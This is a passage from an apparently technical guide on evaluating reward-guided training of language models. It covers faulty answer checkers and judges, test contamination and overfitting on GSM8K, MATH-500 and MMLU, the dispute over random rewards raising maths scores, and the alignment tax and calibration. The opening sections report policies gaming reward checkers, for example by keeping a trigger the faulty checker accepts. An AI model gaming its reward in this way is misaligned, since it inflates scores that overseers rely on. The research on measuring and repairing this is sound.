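At the start, 28 of the 700 accepted answers (4%) and 240 of the 300 rejected answers (80%) are wrong. The checker therefore accepts 28 of the 268 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of about 10%. By the end, the reward has risen by 20 points but true accuracy by only about 5. Measuring the checker only at the start would have missed this gap. Reading GSM8K answers is quick because the reader mostly compares a final number with the key.

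### Repairs

When an answer key exists, the safest repair is usually to base the reward mainly on the answer check and give the learned reward less influence. The repairs above do this by bounding the step rewards or by using them only when the answer check gives the answers the same score.

When a reliable checker is too expensive to use at every training step, using it on some steps can still help. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to turn most of the plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two. The policy usually kept the trigger in its answers but also learned to solve the problem, so the faulty checker's error rate stayed high even after accuracy had recovered.

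For learned reward models, the most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers. Ackermann and colleagues avoid this by retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs whose answers the policy has become more likely to write. If the policy has become three times as likely to write the preferred answer and twice as likely to write the rejected one, that pair gets a weight of six. The method improved results on summaries and chat, but they didn't test it on maths.

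Developers can also train a judge to reject the hacks they have found. In experiments by Li, Wu and Liu, this prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. But a new search still found inputs that the repaired judges wrongly accepted 9–31% of the time, so developers need to repeat the same checks on the next policy trained against a repaired judge.

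## Contamination and overfitting to the test

A gain can pass all the earlier checks and still fail to carry over to new problems. The policy's training data may have included the test questions or similar ones, or its developers may have tuned it using test scores. Each of these affects a before-and-after comparison differently.

### Leaked questions, practice and tuning

Contamination often happens in pretraining, so the starting checkpoint and the trained policy have both seen the leaked questions. Suppose a model has memorised 10% of the GSM8K test and always gets those problems right, while training raises its accuracy on the rest from 60% to 70%. Its score goes from 64% to 73%, a gain of 9 points instead of 10. Contamination makes both scores too high but changes the gain only slightly.

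Contamination biases the comparison between the starting checkpoint and the trained policy if training changes how often the model gives memorised answers. If 10% of the test problems are memorised, and the starting checkpoint gets half of them right while the trained policy gets 95% right, this alone adds 4.5 points to the measured gain. The comparison is also biased when the test questions are in the reward-guided training data, because only the trained policy was trained on them.

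Training on the same kind of task as the test is usually legitimate. GSM8K includes training problems for this purpose, and a policy trained on them learns their usual length, layout and tricks, which helps on new problems of the same kind. However, the starting checkpoint may score lower mainly because the task is unfamiliar, in which case the gain overstates the difference in general ability.

Repeated tuning against the test, such as choosing checkpoints by test score, can inflate a score even when no test questions have leaked. If developers tune only the trained policy and not the baseline, the measured gain includes all of the inflation.

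### How memorised solutions affect a score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores hardly changed with up to 10 copies but rose sharply at around 100. Accuracy fell to almost zero when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which shows that the gains came from memorization.

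Most of the models assigned noticeably higher probability to the test text after training on even one copy of it, but their scores stayed near the baseline. Evidence that a model has seen a test therefore doesn't prove that seeing it raised the model's score.

Sampling made memorised solutions much less reliable. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but it cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. A model reproduces a memorised solution token by token, and one wrong token can ruin it. If each token has a 99% chance of being the memorised one, the model reproduces a 100-token solution without error 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time.

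This suggests one way reward-guided training could make a model reproduce memorised answers. Such training often raises the probability of answers the policy already favours. If the chance of reproducing each token rises from 99% to 99.9%, the model reproduces the whole 400-token solution 67% of the time. However, Schaeffer and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and their models were much smaller than those in most studies of it.

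Later training can also make a model forget a test it was trained on. After further training on MATH's separate training problems, models trained on few copies of the test assigned higher probability to the test solutions, while those trained on many copies assigned lower probability. The heavily contaminated models were learning to solve new problems while forgetting the test, so a before-and-after comparison could hide real progress.

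### GSM1k, a fresh copy of GSM8K

One way to detect overfitting is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The team at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, paid people to write new problems without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and aimed for a given number of solution steps. Other workers solved each problem independently, and the team discarded problems where the answers disagreed. From the rest, it selected 1,205 problems with answers about as large as those in GSM8K and called this set GSM1k.

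GSM8K and GSM1k appear to be equally hard. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two language models that predate GSM8K's release also scored about the same on both tests.

The team tested the models with two prompts. The scores below come from the main one:

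| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap (points) | Gap with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd's Mistral-7B, after reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.1 | 36.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, after reinforcement learning | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

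The leading models of 2024 showed little or no gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models either were good enough to solve new problems regardless of what they had seen, or had cleaner training data. The researchers lean towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and its developers probably didn't clean the data for that model alone. Models with large gaps could still solve many new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved half of GSM1k.

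The two maths models trained with rewards both had gaps of more than 6 points, at least when they followed the prompt's format. DeepSeekMath's 18.7% is almost certainly a formatting failure, since the other prompt gave 76.0%. These gaps don't show that the rewards caused the overfitting. Math-Shepherd's model had supervised training before PPO, and the team did not test the checkpoint between the two stages, so it is unknown how much of the 6.2-point gain from PPO would have appeared on GSM1k.

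Leaked questions explain only part of the gaps. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K test text tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd's model had a large gap although it did not assign the text especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its reward model passed on correct lines of reasoning for GSM8K problems. The Llemma models had almost no gap even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems. The gaps may also come from training data written to resemble GSM8K or from choosing checkpoints by GSM8K score.

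A before-and-after comparison can test for overfitting by checking whether the gain also appears on GSM1k. Suppose a trained policy newly solves 140 GSM8K problems and newly fails 48, a gain of 7.0 points. On GSM1k it newly solves 121 and newly fails 49, a gain of 6.0 points. The paired formula gives standard errors of 1.02 and 1.07 points, so the difference between the gains has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 1-point shortfall on GSM1k is well within chance. It would need to be about 3 points to count as clear evidence of overfitting.

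### MMLU-CF

*MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a replacement for MMLU with less risk of contamination. The team at Microsoft Research collected multiple-choice questions from more than 1,000 websites, reworded them and shuffled the options. Half the time, it also replaced one option with "None of the other choices". It published 10,000 questions and kept another 10,000 private. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on the private questions and 88.0% on MMLU.

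The 14.6-point drop does not measure contamination, because the team deliberately chose harder questions than MMLU's. The larger models' scores all fell, by amounts ranging from 11.3 points for Gemma 2 27B to 18.6 for Qwen2-72B. Contamination could explain some of this spread, but so could differences in how well the models handle harder questions.

Comparing a model's scores on the public and private halves of the benchmark is a cleaner test for contamination, because the halves cover similar subjects at similar difficulty. When Zhao and colleagues introduced the benchmark, models scored within about a point of each other on the two halves. If a later model does much better on the public half, its training data probably included the public questions.

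### Random rewards that raised maths scores

The main dispute about contamination in reward-guided training began with Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by GRPO on a separate set of maths problems, using several different rewards, and tested it on MATH-500:

| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
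| Majority vote | The starting checkpoint's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that the starting checkpoint often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any box with something in it | 13.8 |

(Another version of the results gave 28.8 points for correct rewards.) Random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right, produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse.

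Part of every gain in the table comes from the low starting score that Chandak and colleagues criticised. Shao and colleagues' follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, supports this criticism. An irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training with coin-toss rewards did. But a low starting score doesn't explain why random rewards helped at all, or why they helped Qwen models more than others. Researchers have proposed three main explanations.

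### Explanation 1: training amplified a useful habit

Shao and colleagues argue that training strengthened the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in about 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more. Prompting the model to write code, or rewarding it for doing so, also raised its score.

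Including code more often can't explain the whole gain. Answers with code, answers without it, or both must also have become more accurate. If the accuracy of each kind had stayed the same, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%. Even if every answer had contained code, the score would have been only 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points rather than the observed 21.4.

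The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* explains how random rewards could reinforce what a model already tends to do. Once a token's probability has moved by 20% of its starting value, GRPO's clipping blocks updates that would move it further but allows updates that move it back. For a token that starts at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and their effects roughly balance. For a token that starts at 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which it can never reach. Only the lower limit of 68% matters, so random rewards raise the token's probability on average, and the policy does more of what it already did most often.

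### Explanation 2: training brought out memorised answers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each test question and checked whether they could complete the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

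Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. A model can't normally answer a question whose second half is missing, so this is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included the test. Qwen couldn't complete questions from the newest tests, which rules out a general ability to guess the endings. The results of Shao and colleagues fit this pattern. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' training data ended, rewards other than correct ones changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

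Wu, Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic expressions. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave small and unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. But besides being new, these expressions differ from MATH-500 problems because they contain no words and their answers are long decimals, so the team used a reward that gave partial credit for close answers. Random rewards might have failed because the model was less familiar with the task.

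In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorization inside the model. As they trained Qwen with rewards for wrong answers, the probability it assigned to the correct MATH-500 answers rose, while the probability it assigned to the full text of the problems fell. Neither probability rose in Llama. They could also raise or lower Qwen's scores on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain neurons. This is good evidence that specific parts of the model contribute to the gain, but weaker evidence that the gain comes from memorization, because the team classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards.

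The results on Minerva are a problem for this explanation. Yan and colleagues list Minerva and MATH-500 as the two benchmarks whose scores changed most under uninformative rewards, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of Minerva's 272 questions in the partial-prompt test. The model may have memorized some answers without the exact wording of the questions, but that test provides no evidence of this.

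### Explanation 3: the model was already good at the task

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that uninformative rewards work when a model is already strong at a task, whether or not it has seen the test. They measured strength by pass@k. To separate strength from contamination, they included KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning puzzles designed to need little background knowledge. Here are some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

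| Test | Questions completed from the first 60% | Start | Format reward | Random reward | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 21.2 | 40.8 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| KOR-Bench, Operation | 0 | 27.2 | 37.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| KOR-Bench, Puzzle | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 16.8 |

The model could not complete the text of any Operation question, yet random rewards nearly doubled its score on them, so random rewards can produce gains without leaked questions. They barely improved its score on the Puzzle questions, which the model was bad at. On MATH-500, the random reward beat the format reward by only 2.2 points, so learning to present answers properly may explain most of the gain.

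*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a related explanation. It argues that random rewards do less harm to accurate models, and it rejects clipping as the cause. When a model is right 80% of the time, four in five randomly rewarded answers are correct, compared with one in five when it is right 20% of the time.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the accuracy of the rewarded answers is enough to explain the gains. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after its developers had switched to more task-focused data. Both trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each source of answers. The test consisted of synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K:

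| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint in training | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the quality of the rewarded answers can't fully explain the gain. Mao and colleagues conclude that this checkpoint had abilities it was not yet using, and that random training sometimes brought them out. Their prompt also asked for GSM8K's hash marks, so some of the gain may have come from learning the format.

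The results varied widely between runs. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, but the average gain was 4.5. A developer who ran this experiment once could have concluded that random rewards do nothing or that they greatly improve performance.

These three explanations can all be partly right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has almost certainly seen much of MATH-500, and memorization probably contributed to its gains there. But random rewards also helped on puzzles and synthetic problems with no sign of a leak, so memorization can't explain every case. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open. In all three explanations, the random reward brings out something the model already had, because random rewards carry no information about which answers are right.

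### What the dispute implies for GSM8K

The direct evidence of leaked questions in this dispute comes from MATH-500 and other competition tests. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did not run their completion test on GSM8K, and Zhang and colleagues did not report GSM1k scores for any Qwen model. We therefore can't use the 54.6% to estimate how much of GSM8K Qwen has memorised.

We also can't assume that GSM8K is cleaner. Its test problems and solutions have been public since 2021, and many developers train on its official training set or on imitations of it. In the experiment closest to GSM8K, Mao and colleagues showed that random rewards can raise scores on grade-school problems even when the test is new. A GSM8K gain on a Qwen model could therefore come from memorization, format or existing ability, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

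### Giving every model the same practice

Familiarity with a task can distort comparisons even when no test question has leaked. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, studied this on MMLU and GSM8K. Newer models often appear better than older ones partly because their developers trained them on similar tasks. The paper's remedy, fine-tuning every model on the same task-related data before testing, removed apparent gaps between newer and older models.

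Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, adapted the idea to tests without suitable training data. They first trained each model by reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, which taught it the format. They then trained it on the test questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with its own majority vote. After this training, the models' rankings on GSM8K became much more similar to those on MathQA, another maths test.

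They also applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several models that other teams had trained from it. In the published results, those models led their base model by an average of 27 points. After the extra training, the lead almost disappeared. The main exception was a model trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, which kept a clear advantage.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task instead of better reasoning. Their study shows that a short round of practice with very few labels can replace most of the benefit of longer training recipes, but this only partly supports their conclusion. The practice is itself reinforcement learning, so the base model may have caught up by learning the same skills as the other models. Qwen may also have memorized answers during pretraining, since one of the tests was MATH-500. Scores were similar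 on questions held back from the practice, but Qwen may have seen those in pretraining too.

### Checks for contamination and overfitting

An evaluator can run the following checks roughly in order of cost:

1. Search for the test questions in the training prompts and in the reward model's training data. Reworded questions escape this kind of search, as Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, points out, and few developers publish their pretraining data. A clean result therefore covers only exact copies in the data that the evaluator can see.

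2. Give the starting checkpoint the first 60% of each test question and count how many it completes exactly. The same test on questions written after the model's training data ended shows how often it succeeds by guessing. If there are many exact completions, it helps to calculate the gain separately for the questions that the checkpoint could and couldn't complete. A gain that appears mainly on the first group probably comes from memory. Statistical tests of whether a model has seen a particular text are less useful here. Braun cites work in which they did barely better than chance on pretraining data, and his own method, which looks at a model's internal activations, reached no verdict.

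3. Test both models on fresh or altered questions. GSM1k and MMLU-CF are suitable, or the evaluator can change the numbers in existing problems. If the florist buys 7 bunches of 10 tulips instead of 5 bunches of 12, she has 22 left to sell and gets $44. A model that still answers 24 has probably memorised the original. The altered problems should be about as hard as the originals, and the comparison should be between the gains on the two versions, since some models find any unfamiliar wording harder.

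4. Repeat the training on a second model family. Shao and colleagues recommend this because so many results come from Qwen models alone. They found that two published methods, one that trains on a single example and one that trains on majority votes, matched correct rewards on Qwen but often brought no gain on other families. OLMo is a good choice because its training data is public, which makes the first check possible for pretraining as well.

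5. Train with a random reward and with a format reward, using several seeds for each. In the results of Shao and colleagues, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points. On 500 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points, so the advantage is probably real but much smaller than the headline gain of 29.1. The spread in Mao and colleagues' runs shows why a single seed is not enough.

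6. Keep some tests out of development entirely. The Tülu 3 team divided its tests into a development set, which it used to guide its decisions, and an unseen set for the final evaluation. A gain on the unseen tests can't come from tuning against them, although their questions may still have leaked into pretraining. The protection also lasts only as long as the developers don't go back and change the model after seeing the results.

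## What reward-guided training does to knowledge scores

Training a language model on preferences or maths problems should teach it few facts, yet its MMLU score often changes by a point or more afterwards. A lower score may mean that the model has lost knowledge, or that it has changed how it presents answers, how often it refuses, or how long it reasons before answering.

### Why a reward adds few facts

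A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information about an answer, and so does a person's choice between two answers. When the policy writes the answers itself, it can learn a fact from the reward only after guessing it. If a policy gives the right year for a treaty in only one answer out of a thousand, GRPO will almost never have a correct answer to reinforce, and training on maths doesn't include the question at all.

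Some kinds of training can add facts. DPO uses a fixed dataset of answers, and a preferred answer written by a person or a stronger model may contain something the policy didn't know. Multiple-choice questions with an answer key can also teach facts, because a policy that guesses among four options earns the reward a quarter of the time, and training reinforces those correct guesses. But the policy learns the answers to the training questions, which helps on MMLU only where the test asks about the same facts.

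### Four reasons for a changed MMLU score

The two ways of scoring MMLU, by option probabilities and by written answers, react differently to each cause:

| What changed | Score from option probabilities | Score from written answers | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model forgot facts | Falls | Falls | Worked examples in the prompt don't restore the score |
| It presents answers differently | May fall | May fall or rise | A better extractor or a few worked examples remove the change |
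| It refuses more questions | Changes little | Falls | Refusals cluster in subjects such as virology |
| It reasons for longer | Changes little, or falls | Rises | Gains cluster in subjects that need calculation |

An evaluator who scores both models by written answers and by option probabilities can therefore rule out some causes. Suppose the written-answer score falls from 70% to 66% while the option-probability score stays the same. If the trained policy refuses 3% of the questions, and the starting checkpoint answered 70% of those correctly, refusals account for 2.1 of the 4 points. The evaluator can look for the rest among answers that the extractor couldn't read. If the written-answer score rises instead, the evaluator should also prompt the starting checkpoint to reason, since the gain may disappear once both models do so.

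*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests using worked examples to test whether a model has forgotten a skill or training has only suppressed it. If a few examples restore the skill, it was suppressed, and if even many examples don't, it was forgotten. Recovery is stronger evidence than failure to recover. Examples about other questions can't supply a missing fact, such as a date, so if the score recovers, the model still had the knowledge. If the score stays low, the model may still have the knowledge but be failing to use the examples.

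Analyzing subjects separately helps only when the groups are large enough. In the earlier equivalence test example, training changed the result on about 13% of MMLU questions. At that rate, the standard error for a subject with 100 questions is 3.6 points, so its score must change by about 7 points to be distinguishable from noise. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which introduced the dialogue model Sparrow, had this problem. Its topic-by-topic comparison of Sparrow with a prompt-only version could not distinguish the two models on any topic. A group of 3,000 questions needs a change of only about 1.3 points, so it is better to sort the 57 subjects in advance into a few groups, such as those that mostly need calculation and those that mostly need recall.

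### Early measurements of the alignment tax

Researchers began measuring the alignment tax, the loss of ability that alignment can cause, before they applied reinforcement learning. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used only a prompt that told models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The prompt lowered small models' scores on two Python coding tests but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, formatting details affected scores far more than the prompt did.

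The best-known early case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 to imitate written demonstrations, then ran PPO against a reward model fitted to people's rankings of model outputs. People much preferred the result to GPT-3, but its scores dropped on answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most likely continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and translating French to English. The passages in SQuAD and DROP supply the facts, so forgetting facts is unlikely to have caused the losses on those two tests.

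Their remedy was to mix ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

The coefficient γ sets how strongly the policy must keep predicting the kind of text that GPT-3 learned from. A suitable γ eliminated the declines on SQuAD and DROP with little loss of reward. Raising the KL coefficient β instead reduced reward substantially and never fully restored either score. One likely reason is that the KL penalty covers only the policy's answers to the training prompts, while the pretraining mix covers a wide range of other text. Even with this mix, the model in the main comparison still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation, though it beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag.

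The effect of training also depended on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of several sizes and tested them on MMLU and six other question-answering and text-completion tests. Without worked examples in the prompt, the small models lost accuracy, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained on every test except TriviaQA. With worked examples, the large models did about as well as before training. This suggests that training mostly taught them what a question was asking for, which worked examples also do. TriviaQA is the purest recall test of the seven because it asks for facts without supplying a passage or answer options, so the lack of improvement there fits the idea that preference training adds few facts.

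Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the difference between small and large models. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it suited the large models better. The multiple-choice prompt also listed the options, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

Bai and colleagues warned that training narrows a model's range of outputs, which makes rigidly formatted tests harder to interpret. After training, models were less than a tenth as likely to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, so gender bias measurements based on such sentences were mostly noise. Scoring MMLU by the probabilities of the answer letters has the same weakness if the trained model rarely starts a reply with a bare letter.

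Sparrow showed almost no tax on MMLU with worked examples, but later work found that the amount of training matters. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), the tax grew as the reward rose during training. The best trade-off came from averaging the weights of the model before and after training:

new weights = (1 − a) × starting weights + a × trained weights

With a = 0.5, each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two models, and developers can change a without retraining. Replaying old training data, which is similar to the InstructGPT remedy, worked less well in that comparison.

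### Calibration

A model can keep its MMLU score and still become worse at indicating when it might be wrong. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose it gives its chosen option a probability of 80% on each of 100 questions and gets 80 of them right. If training raises that probability to 95% and the model still gets 80 right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

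The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. The evaluator groups questions by the model's confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a group of 60 questions has a gap of 15 points and a group of 40 has a gap of 5, the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports such gaps on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

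Reward-guided training can damage calibration because it rewards picking the likeliest answer rather than assigning accurate probabilities. Suppose a question has two options and the first is right 80% of the time. A policy that samples each option in proportion to its chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while one that always picks the first earns 0.80. Training therefore pushes the probability of the first option towards 100%. Training on text prediction doesn't have this effect, because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

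OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 fits this account. The model's average score on multiple-choice exams barely changed after RLHF, but its calibration on MMLU became clearly worse. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared a smaller base model, Mistral-7B, with two versions called Zephyr, one with supervised training only and one that also had DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated, which points to DPO as the cause, at least for this family.

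Overconfidence is common in released models too. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini gives a confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions and GPT-4o on 22.7%. After a correction fitted on questions with known answers, GPT-4o's calibration error on MMLU was 4.8%. But a correction based on confidence alone can't distinguish between questions that all have a confidence of 1.0.

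Poor calibration also affects the scoring method described earlier that averages the probability of the correct letter to reduce noise. Suppose a model gives its chosen option 70% and each other option 10%, and is right 70% of the time. Its average probability for the correct letter is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 52%. If training raises the chosen option to 97% and lowers the others to 1% each, the average becomes 68%, a rise of 16 points even though no answer has changed. This makes the method unreliable for comparing models before and after reward-guided training.

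### How large the tax is in recent models

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) measured the alignment tax from DPO on preference data released by Bai and colleagues. The table shows the results for the helpfulness data. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

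| Model and training data | MMLU | GSM8K | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 68.78 | 84.91 | 61.64 |
| All 43,835 pairs | 66.22 | 76.27 | 65.40 |
| Random 5% of pairs | 68.22 | 83.17 | 64.80 |
| Selected 5% of pairs | 68.46 | 85.60 | 66.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 73.49 | 84.08 | 62.84 |
| All 43,835 pairs | 73.02 | 83.85 | 66.17 |
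| Random 5% of pairs | 73.37 | 84.00 | 64.76 |
| Selected 5% of pairs | 72.89 | 84.69 | 66.23 |

After training on all the data, Llama lost 2.6 points on MMLU and 8.6 on GSM8K, both well beyond sampling error, while Qwen's scores hardly changed. Kim and colleagues scored MMLU by option probabilities, so neither refusals nor a faulty extractor can explain Llama's loss there. That loss could reflect forgetting or a shift in the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. For GSM8K, the models wrote out their answers, so some of Llama's loss may be due to format.

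*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to stop training when the alignment tax passes an acceptable level, typically a fall of 2–5% on MMLU. Llama's MMLU loss is within that range, so a developer who set the limit near the top would have let this run continue. But the model also lost 9.9 points on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, so MMLU alone is a poor way to detect the alignment tax.

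Selecting 5% of the pairs removed nearly all of Llama's losses, but most of that benefit came from training less. The full data set takes about 1,030 updates and a 5% sample about 50. A random sample recovered 2.0 of the 2.2 points that selection recovered on MMLU, and 6.9 of the 9.3 on GSM8K. Both remaining differences are within sampling error. The clearest evidence for selection comes from Llama's training on the harmlessness data, where selection beat the random sample by 3.8 points in preference accuracy with no greater loss of general ability.

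A separate experiment gives better evidence that the choice of pairs matters, because it held the amount of data equal. Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs by each of three measures, split each ordering into fifths, and trained a policy on each fifth. The first measure is how strongly the starting checkpoint already prefers one answer, based on the average log-probability per token. If it strongly prefers the chosen answer, little is left to learn, and if it strongly prefers the rejected one, training has to reverse that preference. Training on the fifth with the most extreme preferences lowered the average score on five general tests by 3.5 points, compared with 0.1 points for the fifth with the mildest.

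The second measure is the difference in length between the two answers in a pair. Training on the fifth of pairs with the largest differences lowered knowledge scores by 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 points for the fifth with the smallest. The third measure is how similar a pair's wording is to general-ability tests. It had little relation to forgetting, but it did predict how much the policy learned about preferences. Pairs least like those tests raised preference accuracy by 3.8 points, and pairs most like them raised it by 1.7.

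The loss can also differ greatly from task to task, as Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, found by repeating one training run with eight seeds. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, had already had supervised training on questions about company filings. Yuan then trained it on 549 preference pairs, most of which favoured long, detailed answers, using a version of DPO that also rewards predicting the chosen answer. The three tests had 160 items each:

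| Task | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a filing | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| Writing a structured tool call | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
| Sorting a query into one of five categories | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

Only the extraction task passed an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. The average loss over the three tasks was 11 points, which isn't representative of any of them. The sorting task lost the most in every seed, but its final accuracy ranged from 49% to 77% across seeds, so a single run would have given a poor estimate of the loss.

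Yuan's scoring also separates format errors from content errors. By the end of training, 10.6% of the sorting answers used an invalid label and 25.8% used a valid but wrong one, so most of the errors were in content. On the extraction task, the apparent drop in accuracy partway through training was almost all due to format. Accuracy was 61.6% when an exact match was required, but 98.8% when "Item 1" was accepted for "1". These are narrow tasks on one small model, so we can't use the results to predict a change in MMLU. Yuan suggests that the sorting task suffered because a bare label is so unlike the long answers that the training favoured, but three tasks are too few to confirm this.

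Part of an apparent tax may also come from before preference training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. After identical supervised training and DPO, the models with the added documents scored 47–51% on MMLU, compared with 53% for the model without them. Each kind of model had only one training run, so variation between runs could explain some of the gap. A developer who compared only the finished models might attribute to DPO a difference that existed before it.

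### Rewards for questions in many subjects

Some developers have tried to raise knowledge scores directly by rewarding correct answers in subjects other than maths. The main obstacle is checking the answers, because a short program that can compare two numbers can't match "banks hold fewer reserves" to the reference answer "commercial banks' reserves fall".

One solution is to use a language model as the checker. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, did this for medicine, chemistry, psychology, economics and education. They found that different language models largely agreed on whether an answer was right when given an expert's reference answer. Su and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model to make these judgments. Policies trained with it gave better free-form answers than much larger open models, including Qwen2.5-72B. However, the larger models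 had not had the same training on these tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

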